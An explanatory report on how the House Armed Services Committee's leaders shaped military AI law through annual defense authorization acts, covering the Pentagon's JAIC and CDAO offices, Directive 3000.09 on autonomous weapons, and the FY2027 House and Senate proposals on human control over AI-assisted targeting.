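# House Armed Services Committee leaders and their military AI provisions

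## The committee, its leaders and how an AI provision becomes law

The House Armed Services Committee (HASC) oversees the Department of Defense for the US House of Representatives. Each year it writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the department and authorizes its spending. Separate appropriations bills provide the money. Congress has passed an NDAA 65 years in a row. Few other bills are so likely to become law, so members try to attach their proposals to it, including many that have little to do with the military. Most of the law Congress has made on military AI is in NDAAs. Each act is named for a fiscal year. President Trump signed the FY2026 act in December 2025, and Congress was still working on the FY2027 bill in early December 2026.

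The AI provisions fall into a few groups. Some concern the Pentagon's central AI office. This was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) from 2018 until 2022, when the Pentagon folded it into the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which can mean the official or the office). Others concern autonomy in weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. AI decision-support systems, by contrast, recommend targets, weapons or plans to people and do not fire. The newest provisions deal with how the Pentagon adopts commercial AI models and keeps them secure.

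### Who has led the committee

The chair comes from the party with the House majority, decides what the committee takes up, and puts forward the draft bill. The ranking member leads the minority and cannot set the agenda, but can trade votes and negotiates the final text with the chair and their two Senate counterparts. The head of a subcommittee holds hearings on a narrower subject and prepares the draft provisions on it. The subcommittee for AI is now Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI), which has had three other names since 2015.

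| Years | HASC chair | HASC ranking member | Subcommittee responsible for AI | Its chair | Its ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Mac Thornberry (R-Texas) | Adam Smith (D-Wash.) | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Joe Wilson (R-S.C.) | Jim Langevin (D-R.I.) |
| 2017–2019 | Thornberry | Smith | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Elise Stefanik (R-N.Y.) | Langevin |
| 2019–2021 | Smith | Thornberry | Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Langevin | Stefanik |
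| 2021–2023 | Smith | Mike Rogers (R-Ala.) | Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems | Langevin | Stefanik, then Jim Banks (R-Ind.) from mid-2021 |
| 2023–2025 | Rogers | Smith | CITI | Mike Gallagher (R-Wis.), who left Congress in April 2024 | Ro Khanna (D-Calif.) |
| 2025–2027 | Rogers | Smith | CITI | Don Bacon (R-Neb.) | Khanna |

The committee's chair and ranking member swap posts when the House majority changes, as happened in January 2019 and January 2023. Smith has held one post or the other throughout the period, so he has bargained over every NDAA in it. The Republican leader changes more often because a party rule limits a member to three consecutive terms as a committee's leader, including terms as ranking member. Thornberry reached that limit in January 2021, when he left Congress, and Rogers will reach it in January 2027.

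### From subcommittee print to signature

An AI provision often starts in a subcommittee print, the draft text and explanations that a subcommittee contributes to the bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to seven prints, one for each subcommittee. A print contains proposed law and may also contain directive report language, which is a set of instructions to the Pentagon, usually to deliver a briefing or a study, that goes into the committee's report on the bill. Report language is not law, but officials have reason to comply because the same committee will write next year's bill.

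The chair then puts a full draft, the chairman's mark, before the committee. Text in the mark stays in unless a majority votes to remove it, but the committee can also add provisions the chair opposes. In June 2026 Rogers argued against an amendment to widen the military's right to repair its own equipment, and the committee adopted it by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

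At that meeting, called the markup, members worked through about 900 amendments in 14 hours. That was too many to debate individually, so the committee groups amendments that draw little objection into "en bloc" packages and votes once on each package. The first package for the CITI subcommittee, which the House Armed Services Committee published in June 2026, held 65 amendments. It included AI items along with others on military prosthetics, quantum networks and foreign weather modification. A member's vote on such a package is almost no evidence of what they think of any one AI provision in it.

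The bill next goes to the House floor, where HASC's leaders have less control. The House Rules Committee, in effect an arm of the majority leadership, chooses which amendments the full House may vote on. For example, HASC approved its draft of the FY2026 bill in mid-July 2025 (Shane, 2025, *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms*), and the House later passed its version by 231 to 196, with Smith opposed. In a statement published by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, Smith thanked Rogers for a bipartisan committee bill but accused Republican leaders of then adding "countless partisan amendments" and refusing to include meaningful Democratic ones, for the third year running.

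Members risk fairly little by voting no at this point, because the House version is only a starting position for talks with the Senate. Congress used to hold those talks in a formal conference committee, but in recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees have mostly settled the compromise text among themselves. For FY2026 they reached agreement on a Sunday evening in December, as MeriTalk's *Congress reaches deal on FY26 defense bill* reported, and released the text the next day. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the remaining steps. The negotiators drafted their agreement as a House amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated Senate bill that served as a shell. The House approved it on December 10 by 312 to 112, the Senate followed on December 17 by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18 as Public Law 119-60.

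By then an ordinary House member could in practice only vote for or against the whole package, which ran to almost 3,100 pages according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). Smith supported it, explaining that he had accepted provisions he opposed and given up others he wanted, but thought the bill was good for national security on balance. A ranking member's bargaining power comes mostly from the majority's need for minority-party votes. Republicans supplied 197 of the 312 votes in favor and Democrats 115, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA*, so Republicans could not have passed the bill alone if every Democrat had opposed it.

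According to the same report, Speaker Mike Johnson removed a requirement that the military's health insurance cover fertility treatment for troops, even though the House, the Senate and the committee leaders had all approved it. Two more provisions were removed at leadership level after a reported White House veto threat, one on bases named for Confederate officers and one on the bargaining rights of civilian employees. None of these provisions concerned AI, but AI provisions are part of the same bill and have no special protection from removal.

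Even after a provision is signed into law, the Pentagon may not comply with it. Smith complained during the December debate that Hegseth's Pentagon had withheld information that earlier laws required it to give Congress. The same could happen with AI, because many of the committee's AI provisions call for reports and briefings.

### Who wrote a provision

Provisions in the House bill often did not originate with the chair. Their origins can be traced back from the compromise text, whose accompanying explanatory statement shows, section by section, whether a provision came from the House bill, the Senate bill or both. If a House provision already appears in the chairman's mark or the subcommittee prints, it came through the chair or the subcommittee and their staff. Otherwise, somebody added it later. The committee's amendment list gives the sponsor's name and a log number for each amendment,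 and floor amendments also carry their sponsors' names.

Authorship can spread well beyond the committee's two leaders. Neither Rogers nor Smith sponsored any of the 65 amendments in the first CITI package for FY2027. Bacon and Khanna sponsored four each. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who leads neither the committee nor this subcommittee, also sponsored four, all on AI. If these amendments become law, a reader would learn very little about Rogers's views from the label "Rogers provisions." It would be fair to say that he let them through, which has some significance because a chair who objected could have forced a separate debate.

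The list's one-line summaries don't make clear whether an amendment would write law or only add report language. An amendment on prosthetics by Austin Scott of Georgia is summarized as a measure to "require a strategy" for domestic production, but its text is directive report language requesting a briefing. An amendment by Rich McCormick, also of Georgia, has a similar summary, but its text would add a section to the bill requiring the Army to start, within 90 days of enactment, a pilot program on securing its AI systems. The only way to tell the two kinds apart is to check the full text, where the opening line is usually enough. It places the amendment either "in the report to accompany H.R. 8800" or in a numbered title of the bill.

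The member who sponsors a provision may not have drafted it. Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, sponsored an amendment on AI tools for cleaning up Air Force maintenance data. According to its entry, the request was adapted from a numbered legislative proposal. The proposal probably came from the Pentagon, which sends Congress a batch of them every year.

Some provisions also have more than one source. The FY2026 act centered on an overhaul of Pentagon purchasing. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, traces the House version of the overhaul to the SPEED Act, which Rogers and Smith announced together in June 2025, and the Senate version to the FoRGED Act of December 2024. Credit for the merged text belongs to both chambers and both parties. The same caution about assigning credit applies where House and Senate provisions on AI overlap.

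### The FY2027 bill

HASC approved the FY2027 bill, H.R. 8800, by 44 to 12 late on June 4, 2026. Republicans have only a narrow majority on the committee, so at least a dozen Democrats must have voted for the bill, even though many in their party attacked the $1.15 trillion it would authorize and the war with Iran was a concern in the debate. The committee also voted 29 to 27 to adopt an amendment that would write into law the name "Department of War", which the Trump administration uses for the Department of Defense.

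That support did not last. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version in June, but a motion to open debate in the Senate failed on July 14 by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats objected to the overall level of spending and, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported, to the handling of the Iran war. Eight days later the House passed H.R. 8800 by 216 to 212. MeriTalk printed the tally as 219 to 206, but 216 to 212 is almost certainly right. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* and the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* both give that tally, and the Examiner's count of opponents (205 Democrats and seven Republicans) adds up to 212.

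Only six Democrats voted for the bill, and Smith was not among them. Democrats objected to the Iran war, the bill's price and a plan by Republican leaders to merge the NDAA later with a disputed bill on voter eligibility. Rogers told the House that the vote was "just a single step in a long process" and promised bipartisan work on the final text. He was in effect asking members to give less weight to the House's own bill, which was reasonable given what happened to the FY2026 version.

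In mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate version had cleared only committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers negotiated anyway. By December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune thought the NDAA could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on", according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. The vehicle he had in mind was a year-end package that would also keep the government open past December 11 and include a farm bill.

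House Republican leaders preferred to pass a stopgap funding bill alone and perhaps take up the NDAA in a separate package the following week, according to Politico, as cited in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026). On December 7 the Senate scrapped a planned procedural vote on the package. Rosenberg's *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (2026) reported that lawmakers were nearing a deal on the NDAA but did not have one, and that Democrats were still pressing to bar money for offensive operations against Iran as part of the wider package.

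As of December 7, the FY2027 bill was not law, and its AI provisions were still proposals. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, and this one ends on January 3, 2027. If the negotiators miss that deadline, the next Congress, in which HASC will have a different chair, will have to introduce a new bill.

### The 2026 election and the change of leadership

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 by a wide margin. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a majority in the Senate, and Smith is set to return as HASC chair, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Jack Reed of Rhode Island will lead the Senate committee. The day before the election, *Why a Top House Democrat Now Supports Impeaching Trump and Hegseth* (Popli, 2026) reported that Smith, who had been wary of impeachment in May, now supported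 it.

The day after the vote, Smith set out his plans in the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026). His first priority is oversight of the Pentagon, with more public testimony from senior officials and a revived subcommittee for investigations. He also wants a defense budget below $1 trillion and continued bipartisan work on acquisition. AI does not appear in the statement. It could easily come up in the contracts that Smith wants to examine for favoritism, but that is a guess.

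Rogers loses the chair because Republicans lost the majority. Under the party's term limit he would also need a waiver to become ranking member, so Republicans will probably choose somebody else. Bacon announced in 2025 that he would not run again, and he leaves Congress in January. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the CITI subcommittee, would be the natural choice to lead it, though parties settle subcommittee posts only when a new Congress organizes. Some of the members who wrote smaller provisions are also leaving, including Scott DesJarlais of Tennessee and Jeff Crank of Colorado, who both lost their seats. Each had sponsored two amendments in the first CITI package.

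## Building the Pentagon's central AI office, from the JAIC to the CDAO

Between 2018 and 2025, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to name an official responsible for AI, decided whom that official would report to, gave the Pentagon's AI office powers to hire staff and sign contracts, assigned it tasks, and demanded reports. But Pentagon leaders used memos to create the office, to replace it, and, in August 2025, to move it down a level.

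### The FY2019 act: a responsible official and a commission

The House first proposed an AI policy and oversight council in May 2018, when Thornberry was chair. A HASC subcommittee print in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense* (2018) proposed that the under secretary for research and engineering set it up. Congress had ordered the creation of that new post in the FY2017 act, also under Thornberry, to move new technology from research into purchasing faster, according to the American Institute of Physics.

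The provision that became law, section 238 of the FY2019 act, came from the Senate. According to the negotiators' explanatory statement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), the Senate version required the same under secretary to coordinate the department's AI work, and the House bill had nothing similar. House negotiators accepted the Senate text with added guidance on governance and oversight, a definition of AI, and different reporting dates. The governance guidance resembles the council in the House print and may derive from it.

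Section 238 gave the Secretary of Defense a year to designate a senior official to coordinate AI development. Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) lists the official's duties, which included writing a strategic plan for adopting AI and working with industry and universities.

The definition of AI in section 238(g) has five parts, and a system needs to fit only one of them:

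- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals

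Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objects that the definition could cover ordinary automation, and that without a threshold for "significant human oversight" people can label conventional software as AI to win funding. He also wonders whether the definition suits large language models, since it was written before them. That worry seems weaker, because these models learn from data and so meet the first part of the definition. Congress has kept using the definition, for example in the FY2021 act.

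The Pentagon established the JAIC in a memo of June 27, 2018, nearly seven weeks before the act containing Section 238 became law on August 13. Officials may well have anticipated the Senate text, but they were not carrying out a statute. Section 238 still often gets credit for the center. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the center as established "pursuant to" that section, and Dalton treats it as a result of the definition. The memo put the center under the department's chief information officer and made it responsible for coordinating AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Its first projects included predicting equipment failures and helping with disaster relief.

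The other main AI provision of the FY2019 act, section 1051, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and credit for it is clearer. Stefanik, who then chaired the subcommittee responsible for AI, had proposed the commission in March 2018 in a separate bill, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). Langevin, her Democratic counterpart, later said he had been proud to join her. The act let members of Congress appoint 12 of the 15 commissioners. In his signing statement (White House, 2018), Trump welcomed the commission but objected to lawmakers choosing most members of a body that was supposed to sit in the executive branch.

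### Why the committee's leaders wanted an office

Stefanik and Langevin gave their reasons at a subcommittee hearing in December 2018, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). Stefanik's were mostly about China. She was "deeply concerned" by headlines predicting an American defeat in AI, and thought that China's "whole-of-society approach" threatened the US advantage. When she asked whether the United States was already behind, Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it was ahead but in danger of losing the lead.

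Langevin was more worried about organization. Earlier that year he had criticized what he saw as "a disjointed, ad hoc approach" to the department's AI policy. He was pleased that the JAIC now existed, but wanted to know how it would divide the work with Porter's office and the military services. He also mentioned the ethics and safety of military AI as part of the new commission's job.

He then pressed Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, on who would own the data the Pentagon collected and whether the JAIC had had trouble getting data sets that belonged to others. Deasy answered that it was too early to say. The center had only just opened and had nearly 30 people. But Deasy had already predicted that data would be the problem "hitting us over and over again" as the first projects rolled out.

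Thornberry's reasons are harder to document. He came to the hearing, and Stefanik told the witnesses that the subject was "of deep interest to him." There is even less evidence of Smith's reasons, though he evidently accepted the idea, since he chaired the committee when it raised the JAIC's rank in 2020.

### The FY2021 act: rank, contracts and advisers

Langevin and Stefanik swapped posts on the subcommittee in January 2019. Their print for the FY2020 bill proposed an AI education strategy and twice-yearly reports to Congress on the JAIC (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense*, 2019). The reporting requirement became section 260 of the FY2020 act.

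A year later they went further. C4ISRNET's *House bill would elevate Pentagon's AI hub to the deputy secretary level* (2020) reported that the subcommittee's draft would take the JAIC away from the chief information officer and put it directly under the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. The subcommittee's stated aim was to "ensure data access and visibility" for the center, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense*. This was a sensible response to the problem Deasy had predicted, because the services hold much of the data a central AI office needs and are more likely to share it with someone who reports to the deputy secretary than with someone who reports to the chief information officer.

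Congress enacted the FY2021 act, named for the retiring Thornberry, on January 1, 2021. Section 232, in U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), made the JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority" for two years. The deputy secretary could extend the arrangement by notifying Congress at least 30 days before the two years ended. The section also required the Secretary, within 180 days, to issue regulations letting the director find, use and share the services' data and AI models.

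The power to sign contracts came from the House. The JAIC had not had this power before, as C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) noted. The text and history of section 808, in U.S. Congress' *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, show that the Senate had no similar provision and accepted the House's with edits. Section 808 gave the director the contracting authority of an agency head and at least ten full-time staff, whom the Secretary had to find among existing personnel. It also came with limits:

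- The director could spend no more than $75 million a year on new contracts, from FY2021 through FY2025.
- The Pentagon had to give Congress a plan at least 30 days before using the authority, and demonstrate a working result by March 15, 2022.
- The authority would end on October 1, 2025.

The $75 million a year was small next to the department's budget of roughly $700 billion, but it was enough for prototypes and small purchases. The center would still need the military services to pay for anything bigger, so section 808 let the center's acquisition executive negotiate agreements with them.

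The final act somewhat weakened the board proposed in the House draft. Langevin and Stefanik's subcommittee had proposed a board of directors, listed as section 218 of the print held by the National Security Archive. FedScoop described it as a mix of senior officers, Pentagon civilians and private-sector leaders who would help steer the center. Section 233 of the act instead created a board of advisors, made up entirely of outside experts appointed by the Secretary. They meet at least quarterly, advise on strategy, ethics, staffing and hardware, and send Congress a yearly summary of their activities.

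Deasy had said in 2018 that the JAIC would borrow people from the services, pair them with data scientists and send them back. In Section 231, Congress also required the Pentagon to add to its twice-yearly reports which jobs these people went to afterwards and whether their time at the center had hurt their careers.

In 2020 the national security commission also proposed to Congress a steering committee of senior officials on emerging technology. Section 236, which expired in October 2024, allowed the Secretary to set up such a committee but did not require it. Langevin and Stefanik led the subcommittee closest to the commission's work, so they were probably involved, though it isn't clear that either sponsored the provision. The evidence of their involvement is stronger for the JAIC's new reporting line, which was in their subcommittee's print.

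### The Pentagon creates the CDAO, and Congress catches up

In a December 8, 2021, memo, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO as the successor to the JAIC, reporting directly to her. The new office also got oversight of the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. According to the Congressional Research Service, a February 2022 memo put the CDAO in charge of strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, and of spreading tools that had proved useful.

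Hicks cited section 238 as her authority. She wanted the department's chief data officer to work under the CDAO, but section 903(b)(3) of the FY2020 act required that officer to report through the chief information officer. Her memo therefore "operationally aligned" the data officer with the CDAO without changing the formal reporting line. Congress repealed the requirement a year later, in section 212 of the FY2023 act.

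U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) mostly replaced the JAIC's name throughout earlier laws. The office kept its special authority to hire scientists and engineers, its contracting authority, its advisers and its reporting duties. Congress extended the reports to 2026 and left the $75 million cap and the 2025 end date unchanged. It also made a previously optional pilot program on sharing data sets with AI developers mandatory.

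Two choices in section 212 mattered more than Congress probably expected. It referred throughout to the official whom the Secretary designates under section 238, rather than naming the CDAO, so the Secretary can designate somebody else. When it rewrote the part of section 238 on roles and responsibilities, it also left out the requirement to report to the deputy secretary. The act became law on December 23, 2022, about a week before the two-year period was due to end. Perhaps the negotiators saw no need to renew the requirement because Hicks had already chosen to have the CDAO report to her. Smith was still chair of HASC, and this was Langevin's last NDAA as head of the subcommittee.

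Later acts mainly gave the office more duties. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions* lists a CDAO Governing Council in the FY2024 act, the first under Rogers as chair. U.S. Congress' *Duties of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council* would add AI models and advanced AI to the council's duties in section 238, which now names the CDAO. The House's FY2027 bill would also make the CDAO responsible for a framework for deploying AI models quickly.

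### The 2025 move

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary since its creation, and the Congressional Research Service calls the change "an effective demotion." Feinberg said the change was meant to bring AI research closer to its use in the field, settle who would look after and fund the department's AI platforms, and simplify management.

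Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the JAIC's first director, thought the move would do harm whatever its intent, because it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority." Supporters argued that having research and deployment under one official would speed up adoption. In 2018, both chambers had also wanted the research chief to be responsible for AI.

The experience of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, supports Shanahan's view. The unit also once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior defense officials reportedly thought that this "impeded its influence." Congress responded in section 913 of the FY2024 act by requiring the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The comparison isn't exact, but the data problem from 2020 also supports his view, because the CDAO now has to go through an under secretary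 before it can ask the deputy secretary to overrule a service.

Rogers and Smith apparently did not propose the same remedy for the CDAO in the FY2026 act, which they and their Senate counterparts settled less than four months after Feinberg's memo. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no change to the office's reporting line. The negotiators did give the CDAO another job. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, puts the office in the leadership of a new team that will set common standards for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. So the committee's leaders still regarded the CDAO as the right place for such work, but they either accepted its lower rank or did not think it worth contesting.

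Statute gave the office lasting duties, but not all of its authority lasted. The Secretary must still designate an official for AI, who must still carry out the tasks in section 238. Congress, however, set the contracting power to expire in October 2025 and let the guaranteed access to the deputy secretary end in 2022. Feinberg promised to preserve the office's "statutory responsibilities," but by then these no longer seem to have included a place in the hierarchy.

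In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) finds that lawmakers in both chambers are worried the Pentagon has not taken advantage of the flexible authorities it has received in recent years.

### Proposals in the FY2027 bills

The Senate's FY2027 bill would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also be the department's chief information officer and principal cyber adviser, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The committee's description of the post does not mention the CDAO. Even if the bill left the CDAO unchanged, the office would lose standing relative to the chief information officer, who oversaw the JAIC until 2021 and was then roughly the CDAO's equal. The chief information officer would become an under secretary, while the CDAO would remain subordinate to a different one.

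In the House, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed a proposal in June 2026 to expand section 238. The proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would name the CDAO as the leader of the department's AI activities under that section and add the task of preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields. The Pentagon would also have to report on how well the CDAO has performed, including any deficiencies in its structure and staffing. But Harrigan's text defines the CDAO to include any successor the Secretary designates, and it does not specify whom the CDAO reports to.

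## Autonomous weapons and human control over force

The Pentagon wrote its own rules on autonomous weapons before Congress legislated on the subject, much as it set up its own AI office before Congress acted. The main NDAA provisions on autonomous weapons all date from the years when Rogers chaired HASC and Smith was its ranking member. Through the FY2026 act, these provisions mostly required the Pentagon to tell Congress what it was doing. The House's FY2027 bill would order the Pentagon to rewrite the rules.

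### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on January 25, 2023. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

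The directive does not define "appropriate," ban autonomous weapons, or require a person to approve each shot. A commander could meet the standard by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to launch a weapon that then finds individual targets by itself.

A small group of senior officials generally has to approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops it and again before the Pentagon fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon has had realistic testing and that its use would be lawful. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defenses against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

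The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop."

The directive is also only policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon updated it in 2023 because of new technology, a changed security environment and the department's own reorganization, but left the core unchanged, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. A later revision could change the core too. On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered a revision through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that.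 The deadline fell in early September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

The Pentagon has been moving faster on organization. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

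### What Congress has required so far

Outsiders can't easily tell how the Pentagon applies the directive. When a reporter asked in September 2023, a spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system," as recounted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since given its own defense committees a better view, one act at a time:

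- **FY2024, section 251:** The Secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of changing the directive.
- **FY2025, section 1066:** The Secretary must report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- **FY2026, section 1061:** The Pentagon must report waivers of the directive. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, each report has to describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The section also adds legal reviews to the FY2025 reporting requirement, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

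These provisions make it harder to change policy quietly, but they don't let Congress block a weapon or a waiver. If Hegseth reissues the directive as Trump ordered, the FY2024 act will require him to notify the committees.

In section 1638 of the FY2025 act, Congress also declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions." The section sets no penalty and doesn't prohibit any particular system.

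### Section 1513 of the House's FY2027 bill

Section 1513 came from the CITI subcommittee, led by Bacon and Khanna. (The FY2026 act has an unrelated section 1513, on AI security.) The subcommittee's print, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has a drafting date of May 19, 2026, more than two weeks before Trump's order. The section therefore wasn't a response to the order, although the two now overlap.

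The Secretary would have one year from enactment to revise Directive 3000.09 and any related policies. The revised rules would have to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as the directive already does, and AI-enabled systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The text gives operational planning, target development, choosing weapons for targets and recommending engagements as examples. Trump's memorandum does not mention such decision-support systems in its instruction on the directive, so the Pentagon could comply with that instruction and still have to do most of what the House text requires.

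Section 1513 lists eight elements that the policies must include, from criteria for sorting systems to periodic reviews. It also states that the Secretary need not suspend any current operation or program during the rewrite. The military already uses AI heavily to plan strikes, and without this clause a commander or a court might wonder whether existing targeting software could stay in use until the new rules were ready.

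Congress would get a progress report after 180 days and a briefing within 30 days after the rewrite is finished. It would then get reports at least twice a year through December 31, 2032, covering which systems and uses the Pentagon had reviewed and whether the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended them. Congress would probably learn more from these than from the existing reports on lethal autonomous weapons, because they would also cover targeting software.

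The section is much less demanding about what the rules should say, and it sets no minimum for human involvement. The Pentagon could comply by requiring a person to approve every strike or only to supervise. Many of the elements also have qualifiers that favor speed. For instance, approval requirements must be "operationally responsive," and human override requirements must be "realistic and combat-effective."

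The committee's summary makes one provision sound more cautious than it is in the bill. According to the summary, the policies would cover "rapid revalidation" of systems, which suggests checking them again after a change. The corresponding element in the bill calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models or data. Pentagon lawyers would follow the bill's wording, though a separate element of the bill does require periodic reevaluation.

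### A program that recommends targets

Suppose a program searches satellite images and drone video for buildings that an enemy's forces are probably using, ranks them, and proposes a weapon for each. An officer approves some of the targets, and aircrews strike them. The military has software that does at least part of this. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the Army, as a tool for analyzing satellite imagery, drone footage and other sensor data.

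The directive's weapon rules don't squarely cover this program, because it doesn't fire anything. The program and the aircraft could arguably count as one weapon system, but it would be semi-autonomous because a person selected each target. Either way, the program wouldn't need the senior review, even if it had done nearly all the work of choosing targets.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definition so that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike itself counts as a weapon system. Section 1513 instead leaves the definition unchanged and brings decision-support software under the rewritten policies as a separate category.

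The bill states its eight elements in general terms. The right-hand column below gives one interpretation of what each could mean for the targeting program.

| Element of section 1513 | What it could demand |
|---|---|
| Criteria for categorizing systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequence | Decide whether proposing targets in a city belongs in a stricter category than proposing ships at sea |
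| Requirements for approval, validation, oversight and authorized use | Name the official who approves the program, and its permitted uses (buildings but not individual people, say) |
| Operator intervention, override and resilience | Let the officer reject or correct an entry, and keep a way of planning strikes if the program fails |
| Auditability, traceability and accountability | Record the data and model version behind each recommendation, and who approved it |
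| Rapid fielding after material changes | Set out what testing a new model or data source needs before officers rely on it, and how fast that must happen |
| Safeguards and notifications for conditional or temporary use | If the program goes to war before full approval, limit its use and specify who must be told |
| Testing and training in proportion to risk | Test officers and software together under time pressure, and train officers to spot bad recommendations |
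| Periodic review | Recheck the program on a schedule, including for uses that nobody planned at first |

A mistaken strike early in the war with Iran shows why some of these provisions would matter. The United States hit a girls' school that it had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS doesn't attribute the mistake to an AI program, but a program using the same data could easily have put the school on a target list. Audit records would help investigators trace such an error afterwards, but preventing it would also require somebody to check how old the data were.

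The pace of attacks can also limit human control. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably worked in parallel, so each could have spent longer than that on a target. Still, officers need time to use a right to override, and section 1513 sets no minimum time or standard for checking.

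Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, thinks extending the directive to such software would be a "big change." Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. An AI system may take the same factors into account, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer.

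### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own FY2027 bill on June 10, and would write much more into law. It would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It also borrows the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment. Unlike section 1513, it then lists features that the systems must have:

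- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or shut the system down
- fail-safes that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- operation in line with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

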